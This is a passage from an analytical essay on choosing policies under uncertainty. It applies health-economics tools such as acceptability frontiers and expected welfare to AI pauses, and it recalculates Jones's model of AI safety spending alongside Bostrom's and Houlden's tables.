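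Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, proposed adding what later authors call the acceptability frontier. At each price, the analyst finds the treatment with the highest average net benefit and plots the share of draws in which that treatment is best. The analyst chooses the treatment by its average net benefit and uses the share only to describe how uncertain that choice is.

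Example A becomes a three-policy problem if the planner can also choose a longer pause. The danger in each draw is the same as before, and the short pause still removes a fifth of it and costs half a year of consumption. The long pause removes three-tenths of the danger and costs a year and a half of consumption. *V* is again the value of a life in years of consumption.

| V | Carry on | Short pause | Long pause | Highest expected welfare | Frontier |
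|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Carry on | 100% |
| 25 to 100 | 80% | 20% | 0% | Carry on | 80% |
| 100 to 108 | 80% | 0% | 20% | Carry on | 80% |
| 108 to 250 | 80% | 0% | 20% | Short pause | 0% |
| 250 to 431 | 60% | 20% | 20% | Short pause | 20% |
| 431 to 1,000 | 60% | 20% | 20% | Long pause | 20% |
| 1,000 to 1,250 | 60% | 0% | 40% | Long pause | 40% |
| 1,250 to 5,000 | 0% | 60% | 40% | Long pause | 40% |
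| Above 5,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Long pause | 100% |

At Jones's figure of 180 years, the short pause has the highest expected welfare but is not the best policy in any draw. On average, it is better than carrying on by 0.335 years, as in Example A, while the long pause is worse than carrying on by about 0.25 years. In the 20 percent of draws with a 10 percent danger, the short pause gains 3.1 years and the long pause gains 3.9, so the long pause is best in all of them. In the other draws, carrying on is best.

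For every *V* between 108 and 5,000, the policy with the largest share of draws is different from the policy with the highest expected welfare. The frontier drops from 80 percent to zero when *V* passes 108, but the short pause and carrying on have equal expected welfare at that point, so the drop does not make the short pause a reckless choice. A frontier of zero means that a planner who learned the true danger would always switch to another policy.

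Even when almost all draws favor one option, health economists advise against using that share to choose. Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues (2006), in *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, analyzed a trial of two approaches to treating an irregular heartbeat in 4,060 patients. Drugs that control the heart rate had a more than 98 percent probability of being the better value, whatever price was put on a year of life. The paper still warns that, in general, analysts should not use the curve to say whether to implement a treatment.

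Recent studies still emphasize which policy is best in the largest share of draws. Wright, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a Risk-Stratified National Breast Screening Programme in the United Kingdom*, compared six options: no screening, the current screening every three years, screening every two years, and three programs that adjust the interval to each woman's risk of cancer. The abstract says that screening every two years is the most likely to be cost-effective when a year of healthy life is worth £20,000. It recommends a risk-based program if the health service lacks the capacity to screen every two years.

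The order is different in the main results, which allow for errors in predicting women's risk. A program called Risk 1, which screens high-risk women every year, moderate-risk women every two years and everyone else every three years, has a net benefit of 15.40163 years of healthy life per woman, compared with 15.40094 for screening every two years. The difference is only about six hours per woman, so choosing either program would be a small mistake at worst.

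The two results come from separate calculations, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wright and colleagues obtained the main results by simulating 3 million women with central parameter values, and the probabilities by running a million draws through a statistical approximation of the model. Another option, Risk 3, is identical to Risk 1 except that women at low risk have a scan every five years. It probably ranks first in some draws where Risk 1 otherwise would, which may also contribute to the disagreement. Repeating the analysis without Risk 3 would show how many draws this affects.

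### Correlation between policies

Garry Barton, Andrew Briggs and Elisabeth Fenwick investigated how such disagreements arise in *Optimal Cost Effectiveness Decisions* (2008). They built a template that used normal distributions to reproduce an earlier comparison of several treatments. They then changed the variances of the treatments and the correlations between them to see how the curves, the frontier and the value of further research changed. Their results include the cases mentioned earlier, in which the optimal treatment never has the highest probability of being best.

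A simple case shows why correlation matters. Suppose that a short pause always produces a welfare of 8, while carrying on and a long pause each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5. The short pause has the highest expected welfare, and its lead of 1 doesn't depend on the correlation between the other two. The shares do:

| Correlation between carrying on and the long pause | Short pause | Carry on | Long pause |
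|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| −0.5 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| 0 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Approaching 1 | 58% | 21% | 21% |

The short pause is best only in draws where both other policies fall below 8. If those two are positively correlated, they tend to fall below 8 together, so the short pause is often best. As their correlation approaches 1, they become nearly identical and split the remaining 42 percent of draws. If they are negatively correlated, one is usually high when the other is low, so the short pause is seldom best.

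For an AI pause, negative correlation seems more likely when the main uncertainty is how dangerous AI is. High danger makes carrying on look bad and the long pause look better than the short one, and low danger does the reverse. Counting draws is then biased against moderate policies.

Summarizing each policy separately can't show this, because each policy's mean and spread are the same in every row of the table. Barton and his co-authors found the same limitation in the cost-effectiveness plane, a standard chart that plots the costs of treatments against their health effects. Changing the correlations altered the acceptability curves but not the chart. An economist who wants the shares therefore has to keep every policy's welfare in each draw, not only the averages.

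Their template also produced the opposite error, in which a treatment that is not the best choice on average at any price for health has the highest probability of being best at some prices. A reader who picked the highest curve at those prices would select it. The treatment was subject to "extended dominance", which means that a mixture of two other treatments could provide the same health for less money.

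The expected value of perfect information, which is the gain in expected welfare from learning the true parameters before choosing a policy, can rise even as the probability of a wrong decision falls. It equals that probability multiplied by the average loss when the decision is wrong. For example, if the probability falls from 40 to 20 percent while the average loss rises from 1 to 3, the expected value of perfect information rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

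### Up to 108 strategies at once

Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, tested how well different charts work when there are many options to compare. They searched papers citing the original work on the curve and the frontier, found nine ways to display the uncertainty, and applied all nine to the simulation results of three published models. The largest model compared 108 schedules of follow-up scans for patients treated for lung cancer.

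The acceptability curves were easy to tell apart in the smallest model and harder to tell apart in a model with 37 breast cancer screening strategies. With 108 strategies, they were unreadable because most of them overlapped near zero. One strategy in the breast cancer model had a probability below 20 percent of being the best value at prices where it had the highest average net benefit. Curves of expected loss, the average shortfall from the best strategy in each draw, stayed readable in all three models. Wolff and colleagues combine the two measures in a heat map. They also scored how easy each chart was to understand, but these scores are weaker evidence because they come from the team's own answers to three questions.

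Researchers disagree about why the curves collapse. Some blame the counting rule, which gives a strategy no credit for a draw in which it falls just short of the best. Another explanation is correlation between the strategies. Wolff and colleagues suspect that both contribute. To test the first explanation, they counted a strategy as acceptable whenever its net benefit was within a small fraction of the best, such as 0.05 percent. This made the curves easier to distinguish, but it helped less in the breast cancer model, possibly because the strategies there are highly correlated.

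The relaxed rule solves the splitting problem in the earlier table. If a policy counts as acceptable when its welfare is within 2 percent of the best, each of the three pauses is acceptable in 60 percent of draws and carrying on is acceptable in 40 percent. The rule is much less reliable for the compromise policy. The short pause is acceptable in every draw with a tolerance of 20 percent, but in only 10 percent of draws with a tolerance of 19 percent.

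Wolff and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerance is arbitrary, but defend their values as conservative because the differences they ignore are smaller than the error in measuring costs and health. No comparable measurements exist for a pause. A percentage tolerance also depends on where the welfare scale starts. Adding 90 to every welfare figure in the compromise table leaves the differences between policies unchanged, but the short pause then scores 98 or 99 in every draw and comes within 2 percent of the best each time.

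Ranking all the policies in each draw, rather than recording only the best, gives some credit to policies that nearly win. For example, the short pause in the compromise table would never rank last. But ranks leave out how much better one policy is than another, and with only two policies they contain the same information as a count of wins. The rank-based display was also among the hardest of the nine to read, even in the smallest model.

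Wolff and colleagues suggest that when many strategies have almost the same expected benefit, a planner may reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as how easily hospitals can follow the schedule. The expected welfare of 11-, 12- and 13-month pauses differs by at most 0.02, so a government deciding between them could likewise pick whichever is easiest to negotiate or verify.

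## Jones's simulations of AI safety spending, recalculated

Jones's paper on safety spending closely resembles a Monte Carlo study of a pause, but its planner chooses from a continuous range, deciding what share of GDP, from zero up, to spend each year on making AI less dangerous. The share of draws favoring any exact level would mean little, so Jones summarizes his 10 million draws in other ways. He reports the average of the optimal levels across draws, the percentage of draws in which the optimum is zero, and the percentage in which it is at least 1 percent of GDP. None of these is the level of spending with the highest expected welfare, but his priors are simple enough that a reader can work out that level without a simulation.

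### How the model trades consumption for safety

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least this large. In his model, a one-time risk of extinction arrives after *T* years, and until then society spends a share *s* of its GDP on reducing it. The risk that remains is

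δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−as), with a = −T ln(1 − ξ)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. If ξ is 0.5, each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk, so spending 10 percent of GDP for ten years halves it once.

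The planner weighs the consumption she gives up against the chance of losing everybody's remaining years. Her best choice satisfies a first-order condition, which says that the last unit of spending costs exactly as much welfare as it gains:

(1 − s)^(−2) = aφδ₀e^(−as) × V × h(T)

The left side is the welfare lost from one more unit of spending. It starts at 1 and rises with *s*, because each dollar matters more to people when they have fewer. The right side is the benefit, where *V* is again the value of a life in years of consumption. The factor h(T) = 0.99^T × (40 − T)/40 discounts the future by 1 percent a year and accounts for a typical 40-year-old having fewer years left by the time the risk arrives. If the right side is below 1 when *s* is zero, the best choice is to spend nothing.

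Jones gives each input a baseline value and a uniform prior:

| Input | Baseline | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀, extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ, fraction of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ, effectiveness of a year's GDP | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| V, value of a life in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline values, the first unit of spending yields benefits worth 4.2 times its cost. As spending rises, the benefit of each additional unit falls and its cost rises until the two are equal at a spending share of 15.8 percent. Spending at that share eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

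Jones also makes a rougher calculation, in which the optimal ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of the risk, the value of life and the elasticity of the risk (the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent). With a 1 percent risk, a value of 180 and a cautious guess of 0.01 for the elasticity, the ratio is 1.8 percent. In the full model, the elasticity at the baseline optimum is 0.275. Most of the difference between 1.8 percent and the full model's 15.8 percent therefore comes from assuming that spending reduces risk much more effectively, an assumption for which nobody has data.

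Jones then changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at baseline:

| Input | Low value | Optimal share | High value | Optimal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| φ | 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.8 | 20.8% |
| ξ | 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| V | 90 | 8.3% | 270 | 20.2% |
| T | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

In this table, doubling the risk from 0.5 to 1 percent raises optimal spending by 7.5 percentage points, and doubling it again adds 7.4, so optimal spending rises far less than in proportion to the risk. The optimum is below 15.8 percent both when spending is much less effective than the baseline, because the money achieves little, and when it is much more effective, because a small amount is enough.

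### The 10 million draws

For each draw, Jones solves the first-order condition with that draw's five numbers. He also runs two variants. One adds modest altruism toward future generations, equivalent to counting one more generation the size of today's population and valuing each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The other raises the top of the range for δ₀ from 2 to 10 percent.

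| | Selfish baseline | Modest altruism | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the optima | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Draws in which the optimum is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Each draw's optimum is again the spending level that a planner who knows the true parameters would choose. The 8.1 percent is the average of these optima across 10 million draws, not the best level for a planner who doesn't know the parameters.

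The two percentages in each column nearly add up to 100. In the selfish baseline, the optimum is positive but below 1 percent of GDP in only 1.8 percent of draws, because it rises steeply once any spending is worthwhile. With the other inputs at baseline, the best choice is to spend nothing if δ₀ is below 0.24 percent and at least 1 percent of GDP if δ₀ is above 0.26 percent. The share of draws with an optimum of at least 1 percent of GDP, 65.1 percent, is therefore close to the probability that an informed planner would spend anything. It would be about as high if the typical optimum were 2 percent of GDP instead of 6 or 8, so it is little help in deciding how much to spend.

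### One share for every draw

Jones's paper does not give the level of spending that maximizes expected welfare. The new calculation below uses his equation and priors and assumes that the five inputs are independent.

The planner averages the benefit of one more unit of spending over all draws and compares that average with the cost, which is the same in every draw. Three of the inputs, δ₀, φ and V, only multiply the benefit, so when they are independent their averages are all she needs. The product of the averages is 0.01 × 0.5 × 180 = 0.9. Her condition is

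(1 − s)^(−2) = 0.9 × E[ae^(−as)h(T)]

The average on the right runs over ξ and T. Averaging over ξ has an exact formula, which for spending near 10 percent of GDP is within 1 percent of T/(0.99(1 + Ts)²), and a numerical integral takes care of T. The two sides compare as follows:

| Share of GDP spent | Cost of the next unit | Average benefit of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 2.45 |
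| 10% | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| 10.6% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 15% | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The best single share is about 10.6 percent of GDP. The equation reproduces Jones's 15.8 percent at his baseline values, and his 16.9 and 10.2 percent when T is changed to 5 and 20 years, respectively.

The same averages give the expected welfare of any spending share, so they can be used to compare how well the planner would do with different summaries of the draws. The gains below are relative to spending nothing and are measured in years of consumption, as defined in the model.

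| How the planner picks a level | Share of GDP | Gain in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The level that is best in the most draws | 0% | 0 |
| The median of the optima | 6.4% | 0.156 |
| The average of the optima | 8.1% | 0.167 |
| The optimum at baseline values | 15.8% | 0.155 |
| The level with the highest expected welfare | 10.6% | 0.172 |

Picking the spending level that is optimal in the largest share of draws does worst. Zero is optimal in a third of the draws, and the splitting problem arises again because the other 67 percent are divided among thousands of levels, each optimal in almost none. A planner who followed this rule would spend nothing and give up the entire gain.

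Comparing spending levels two at a time avoids this splitting of the draws. In every draw, welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as spending increases, so by Duncan Black's median voter theorem, the median of the draws' optimal levels beats any other level in a majority of draws. Jones's chart appears to put that median at 6.4 percent. Spending 6.4 percent is much better than spending nothing, but more than half of the draws favor spending less than 10.6 percent, the level with the highest expected welfare.

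Averaging the optima works well here. At 8.1 percent the planner gets 97 percent of the available gain, because welfare changes slowly near its peak. Nothing guarantees that the shortcut will be this good in another model, and it falls short in both variants too. The best single share is about 24 percent with modest altruism, against an average of 18.4 percent, and about 27 percent with higher risk, against 20.7 percent. (The altruism calculation scales down the remaining years of people alive today, but not the value of the future generation. Jones's own figure of 29.5 percent at baseline values comes out of the equation only in this way.)

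### Why the zeros do not pull the answer to zero

In a third of the draws, the best choice is to spend nothing, but the planner still spends a tenth of GDP because overspending in those draws loses little welfare compared with what spending gains in the others. Consider two equally likely draws that differ only in the danger, which is 0.1 percent in one and 2 percent in the other, with everything else at baseline. A planner who knew which draw was true would spend nothing in the safe one and 23.2 percent of GDP in the dangerous one, an average of 11.6 percent.

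A planner who can't tell the draws apart does best by spending 16.4 percent. If the draw is safe, she has wasted most of the money and is worse off by 0.15 years of consumption, but if it is dangerous, she is better off by 0.63 years. She spends more than 11.6 percent because each dollar brings 20 times more benefit in the dangerous draw. That full difference counts in the average benefit, whereas an informed planner's spending rises only slightly with the danger once the danger is high.

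Likewise, in the 10 million draws, a spending share of 10.6 percent lowers welfare by at most 0.12 years of consumption, which happens when the spending removes no risk. Even if that happened in all of the 33.1 percent of draws where zero is best, those draws would subtract only 0.04 from expected welfare. The overall gain net of losses is 0.172, so the remaining draws must gain more than 0.25 on average.

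The planner's share is 10.6 percent, lower than the 15.8 percent at baseline values, mostly because the effectiveness of spending, ξ, is uncertain. Letting ξ vary while T stays at 10 years lowers the share to 11.9 percent, and letting T vary as well lowers it to 10.6 percent. Uncertainty about the danger, the removable fraction and the value of life does not contribute to the gap. If only those three varied, their averages would equal the baseline and the best single share would be exactly 15.8 percent.

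Uncertainty about ξ makes early spending more valuable and later spending less so. In draws where ξ is close to 1, spending a few percent of GDP removes nearly all the removable danger. These draws raise the average benefit of the first unit from 4.2 to 6.1 times its cost, but by the time spending reaches 10 percent, further spending adds nothing in them. In draws with a low ξ, each further unit removes a little more of the danger, but seldom enough to cover its cost.

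Baseline values and the average of the optima are poor guides for the same reason. Both replace an average over draws with a calculation that leaves out part of the uncertainty. Their results, 8.1 and 15.8 percent, lie on either side of the right answer.

All of these figures depend on the uniform priors as well.

### What ten years of spending cost

The levels in Jones's paper are also inconsistent. At baseline values, he puts the willingness to pay for eliminating all of the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. Society would be paying more than twice what complete removal is worth. Jones does not comment on this discrepancy, which appears in both the January 2025 draft and the March 2025 version. The slides he presented in August 2025 use the same equations.

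The likely source is the first-order condition, which counts T years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. The August slides assume as a baseline that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. With a discounted value of life of about 120 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.3 years of consumption but costs one year.

If the planner must pay for every year of spending, the best choice at baseline values is to spend nothing. The best single spending share under Jones's selfish priors is also zero, because the first unit of spending returns only about half its cost on average. More than 80 percent of draws favor zero, but the rest favor some spending, so the average of the optimal shares is positive. That average is now too high, whereas before it was too low. In the altruism and higher-risk variants, the first unit still returns about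 2.0 and 2.6 times its cost, respectively, so some spending remains worthwhile.

These calculations depend on the assumed shape of the risk function, so they do not settle whether governments should spend money on AI safety. Under that function, a trillion dollars spread over ten years would lower a 1 percent risk to only about 0.99 percent, which may be too pessimistic about the first trillion, given how little anyone spends now. The comparisons between the average of the optima, the optimum at baseline values and the best single share use Jones's equations as he wrote them and show how far apart the three can be. None is a reliable estimate of the right budget.

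### What the percentages support

Jones's percentages support the narrower claim that, given his model and priors, there is about a 65 percent probability that someone who learned the true parameters would want to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety. Jones writes that he ran the simulations partly to illustrate the robustness of his main result, and in his accounting the case for spending does not depend on one favorable combination of inputs.

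In the abstract of his January draft, Jones wrote that it is "optimal" to invest at least 1 percent of GDP in AI safety in most of the scenarios he considered. In the March abstract, he wrote that this spending "can be justified" for most of the scenarios and parameter combinations. The later wording is more careful and easier to defend, because a planner who doesn't know the parameters could reasonably spend 1 percent even if it is not the best amount in any particular draw. Under Jones's equations, spending exactly 1 percent would give the planner about a quarter of the gain available at 10.6 percent.

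Reports of the paper have been less precise. An article for Stanford's business school by Gilson (2026) says that optimal spending in Jones's simulations was slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. That number is the average of the optima, but readers would naturally take it for the best policy. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, says that spending at least 1 percent was justified in almost every scenario Jones looked at. This is true of the cases in which he changed one input at a time, where the optimum was always above 5 percent, but it was true in only 65.1 percent of the simulations.

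Jones told Gilson, "I can’t tell you exactly what the right number is," and added that it is far above current spending. The newspaper article cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI, about 0.03 percent of what 1 percent of American GDP would provide. By Jones's accounting, the gap is so wide that the choice between 8.1 and 10.6 percent is unimportant for anyone deciding whether to spend more.

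In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May, Jones (2026) said it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or $100 billion, on safety. The argument is based on the value of life, and Jones noted that the simple calculation ignores how effective the spending is. Under the equations as published, the claim holds by a wide margin, since the first unit of spending returns about six times its cost on average. If the planner pays for all T years, the claim holds in the altruism and higher-risk variants but not in the selfish one.

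### What the discussants raised

Two economists published or presented comments on the paper. Both question inputs and assumptions that all the draws share, and neither discusses the percentages of draws.

In her comment in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. She asks whether governments value lives this way when the threat is extinction, using asteroids as a test case. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on planetary defense, which lowered the ten-year probability of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for a person with 30 years left to live.

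Chevalier says the calculation is rough, and she doesn't argue that planners ought to use the lower figure. The figure may be lower because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or because they find small probabilities hard to judge. But the difference would matter a great deal in the simulations. Even in Jones's accounting, the best single share falls to zero once a life is worth less than about 30 years of consumption, or $1.6 million. The prior for V starts at 90 years, so no draw comes near that value, however many are run.

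Chevalier also points out that Jones leaves open who would do the spending. Jones models a single planner, but much of the benefit of one country's safety research goes to other countries without their paying for it. Asteroid defense has the same problem, and Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States, while most other countries spend nothing meaningful.

The other discussant, Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praises the paper as bold and transparent, and stresses how uncertain its parameters are. He suggests that a planner might be averse to ambiguity, distrusting any single probability distribution. She would consider a set of possible probabilities of catastrophe and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them.

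Applied to Jones's ranges, this rule gives very different answers depending on what is ambiguous, and it does not automatically favor caution about AI. If the planner knows how effective spending is and is unsure only about the danger, her worst case is a δ₀ of 2 percent, and she spends 23.2 percent of GDP. If she also allows for the possibility that spending has no effect on the danger, her worst case is a high risk that she can't reduce, and she spends nothing.

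Jones's planner chooses once, but Lashkari also notes that society gets information about a likely disaster while it is deciding, so a planner could learn before committing her whole budget.

Lashkari's other concern is that the intensity of AI development and investment in safety may not be separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. In Jones's model, the economy's income is fixed in advance, and safety spending reduces consumption without slowing AI. Jones's August slides list slowing down among the possible strategies for reducing risk, but his 10 million draws don't account for the growth this would forgo. To estimate the share of draws favoring a pause, an economist would have to add that lost growth to the model, with its own prior.

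## How the choice of prior and the number of draws move the result

The share of draws favoring a pause depends on the prior as well as the model, so two economists can run the same model correctly and report very different shares. The share can be computed for any prior, but it is a probability only for someone who believes that prior. Anyone who quotes the share therefore needs to defend the prior.

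### Two priors over the same range

The pause in Example A reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fifth and costs half a year of consumption. It is worthwhile when *d*, the probability of catastrophe without a pause, is above 1.39 percent. Suppose two economists agree that *d* lies between 0.1 and 10 percent but have no idea where. One draws it from a uniform distribution, which makes every percentage point equally likely. The other uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so *d* is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 percent as between 1 and 10 percent.

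Both could describe their choice as neutral, but the uniform prior puts only 9 percent of draws below a danger of 1 percent and the log-uniform prior puts half of them there. For a cutoff *c* in percent, the shares of draws favoring a pause are

uniform: (10 − c) / (10 − 0.1)

log-uniform: ln(10/c) / ln(10/0.1)

The mean danger is 5.05 percent under the uniform prior and (10 − 0.1)/ln(100), or 2.15 percent, under the log-uniform one. The table also includes a 3 percent cutoff, which applies if the same pause costs 1.08 years of consumption instead of half a year.

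| | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean danger | 5.05% | 2.15% |
| Cutoff 1.39%: share favoring a pause | 87% | 43% |
| Cutoff 1.39%: E[D], in years | +1.32 | +0.27 |
| Cutoff 3%: share favoring a pause | 71% | 26% |
| Cutoff 3%: E[D], in years | +0.74 | −0.31 |

With the cutoff at 1.39 percent, changing the prior reduces the share of draws favoring a pause from a large majority to a minority, but the pause has the higher expected welfare under both priors. With the cutoff at 3 percent, changing the prior also changes which policy has the higher expected welfare.

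In this example, choosing by expected welfare is somewhat less sensitive to the prior than following the majority of draws. The two economists' priors have means of 2.15 and 5.05 percent, so they would choose different policies by expected welfare if the cutoff were between those values. The medians are 1 and 5.05 percent, so they would choose differently by majority of draws for any cutoff in that wider range. This result depends on the two distributions. Other pairs of priors can share a median and have very different means, which would make expected welfare the more sensitive rule.

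A planner who finds both economists plausible could mix the priors. With equal weights, the mean danger is 3.6 percent, so the pause is better on average even with the cutoff at 3 percent, although only 48 percent of draws favor it. She should pause if her weight on the uniform prior is above 29 percent, but a majority of draws favors a pause only if it is above 54 percent. She still has to judge the weight herself, so mixing doesn't avoid the problem.

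### Where a defense could come from

An economist can test a prior by asking researchers who know the subject whether they believe what it implies. The log-uniform prior, for example, implies an even chance that the danger is below 1 percent. If the researchers don't believe that, she can change the prior.

The economist also needs to justify the ends of her range. With a log-uniform prior, even the lower end matters. If she lowers it from 0.1 to 0.001 percent, the share of draws favoring the pause falls from 43 to 21 percent, and the mean danger falls to 1.09 percent, below the 1.39 percent cutoff. She would then recommend carrying on, only because she added dangers that are all far too small to justify a pause. The same change barely affects the results under a uniform prior.

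The upper end of the range affects the result under both priors, and some published estimates are far above 10 percent. The 75 percent in Gan's scenario is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. Gan contrasts it with survey medians of 5 to 10 percent and with a 25 percent estimate from Samotsvety, a forecasting group, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. These figures cover different events and periods, so an economist can't simply pool them. If she raises the top of the log-uniform range to 75 percent, the mean danger becomes 11.3 percent and the pause is better on average at either cutoff. At the 3 percent cutoff, 49 percent of draws favor it.

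Gan uses no prior for the productivity of safety research and asks which limits on danger and delay a regulator could guarantee at every productivity she can't rule out. This requires only a lower bound on productivity, which Gan distinguishes from an average or a forecast. But the regulator has to justify the bound, and a rule that meets the limits in the worst case the bound allows may not maximize expected welfare.

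### A table of scenarios is not a sample

Random sampling draws each parameter value in proportion to its prior probability. A table of scenarios instead uses values the author chose, usually to cover a wide range, and gives each one its own row or column whether or not it is plausible. Counting the cells that favor a pause gives every cell equal weight, which amounts to using a prior that nobody proposed.

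Bostrom's table gives the optimal delay before launching superintelligence for seven levels of initial risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and seven rates at which safety work reduces that risk, from zero to 99 percent a year. Launching as soon as possible is best in 19 of the 49 cells, waiting in 29, and never launching in one. Bostrom doesn't count the cells or assign them probabilities, and he includes some "perhaps unrealistically extreme" values to show the full space of possibilities.

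Launching at once is not optimal in 61 percent of the cells in Bostrom's table. Counting each cell equally implies a prior with an average initial risk of 50 percent, a three-in-seven chance that the risk is at least 80 percent, and a three-in-seven chance that safety work removes at least half of the remaining risk every year. Without the columns for initial risks of 80, 95 and 99 percent, the share falls to 43 percent, so most cells favor an immediate launch even though Bostrom's model is the same.

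Counting cells also leaves out how long the delays are. In a later table, where extra years of life have diminishing value, the optimal wait is 3.1 days in one cell and 335 years in another, and each would count as one cell in favor of waiting.

Bostrom's assumptions are simple enough to replace the equal weights with a prior. If everybody waits *T* years and then launches, the expected number of remaining years of life is

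40(1 − e^(−T/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−T/40) × (1 − x(1 − y)^T)

Here *x* is the initial risk and *y* is the fraction of the risk that safety work removes each year. The first term is the expected years of life during the wait. The second is the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the probability of living to see the launch and by the probability that it succeeds. For example, the formula reproduces Bostrom's delay of 9.4 years for a risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year. At that rate of progress, waiting is better than launching at once if the initial risk is above 19 percent, and the threshold falls to 3.4 percent if safety work halves the risk each year.

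The next table keeps Bostrom's seven rates of progress equally likely and changes only the weights on the initial risk. The last column shows the wait with the highest expected welfare for a planner who knows neither the initial risk nor the rate of progress.

| Initial risk | Average risk | Draws in which immediate launch is not best | Best single wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's seven levels, equally likely | 50% | 61% | 2.3 years |
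| Uniform from 0.1 to 10% | 5.05% | 36% | 3 months |
| Log-uniform from 0.1 to 10% | 2.15% | 20% | None |

The best wait ranges from more than two years to none, so a planner who maximizes expected welfare also needs a defensible prior. In the last row, launching immediately is better than waiting by so little that almost any change in the assumptions would reverse the result. All three rows also treat risk and progress as independent. If safety work is slowest where AI is most dangerous, the best wait would change again, and a grid with equal weights can't represent that correlation.

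Counting the cells in a table can't test an assumption that every cell shares. In another model, Bostrom supposes that researchers make rapid safety progress once they have the finished AI to study, which he calls a "safety windfall". He works out the optimal pause once the AI is finished for eight scenarios and the same seven risks, and a pause is best in 44 of the 56 cells. But all eight scenarios include the same windfall, in which the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months and then at 25 percent a year for another year, so the 44 cells aren't evidence that a windfall will occur. Bostrom accordingly says that the optimal pause is often months or a few years *if* the windfall is significant.

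Bostrom assigns probabilities in one place, where he studies the value of safety tests. He gives the planner a uniform prior over the seven risk levels, and points out that the earlier tables assumed she knew the risk. In his first scenario, where the finished AI is available immediately, a planner who knows the risk should launch at once if it is 1 percent, wait 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, wait 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and wait 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. A planner with only the uniform prior and no tests should wait 3.9 years. This is not the optimal wait for any of the seven risks, so the policy with the highest expected welfare is best in none of the draws, like the short pause in the earlier example with three policies.

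Bostrom calls this prior "agnostic", but its average risk is 50 percent. It is agnostic only about which of seven risk levels is right, so the average depends on which seven Bostrom chose. This matters little in a model meant to show how testing works, but it would matter a great deal if a government took the 3.9 years as advice.

### Houlden's tables

"The AI Dilemma", Tom Houlden's post on Jones's earlier model, has two tables about pausing. In one, AI brings 30 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and society can pause for six months before using it. The economy grows by 2 percent a year during the pause, which lowers the annual risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Houlden also varies how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes and how much the planner discounts the future.

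In these cases, the pause raises welfare only when the value of extra consumption diminishes relatively slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, it lowers welfare. The pause raises the value of the future by at most 3.27 percent, and Houlden puts the losses in the range of 0.4 percent. If every gain were 3.27 percent and every loss 0.4 percent, a planner would need only an 11 percent probability of a gain to prefer the pause. The actual cutoff would be higher, since 3.27 percent is the largest gain, and percentage changes under different assumptions about the value of consumption are not strictly comparable. Houlden gives no probabilities and warns readers against taking the results too literally.

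Houlden's other table gives the best length of pause when each year of pausing reduces the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. In the original results, the best length was zero in many cases. It was positive only when risk fell quickly and either returns to consumption diminished slowly or the discount rate was low. One such pause lasted five years and cut the annual risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and another lasted 13 years and cut it to 0.27 percent.

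The original code behind this table searched for a local optimum, meaning a pause that is better than slightly shorter or longer ones, so it could miss a much better pause further away. Houlden corrected the code in August 2025, and the new version finds that a pause is best in some cells where the table shows none. Houlden linked to the new code but left the original table in place, so counting the cells that favor a pause in the post would give the wrong number. Sampling doesn't prevent this kind of error either. A program that picks the wrong pause for certain parameter values will do so every time those values come up, whether there are 1,000 draws or 10 million.

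### How quickly the share settles

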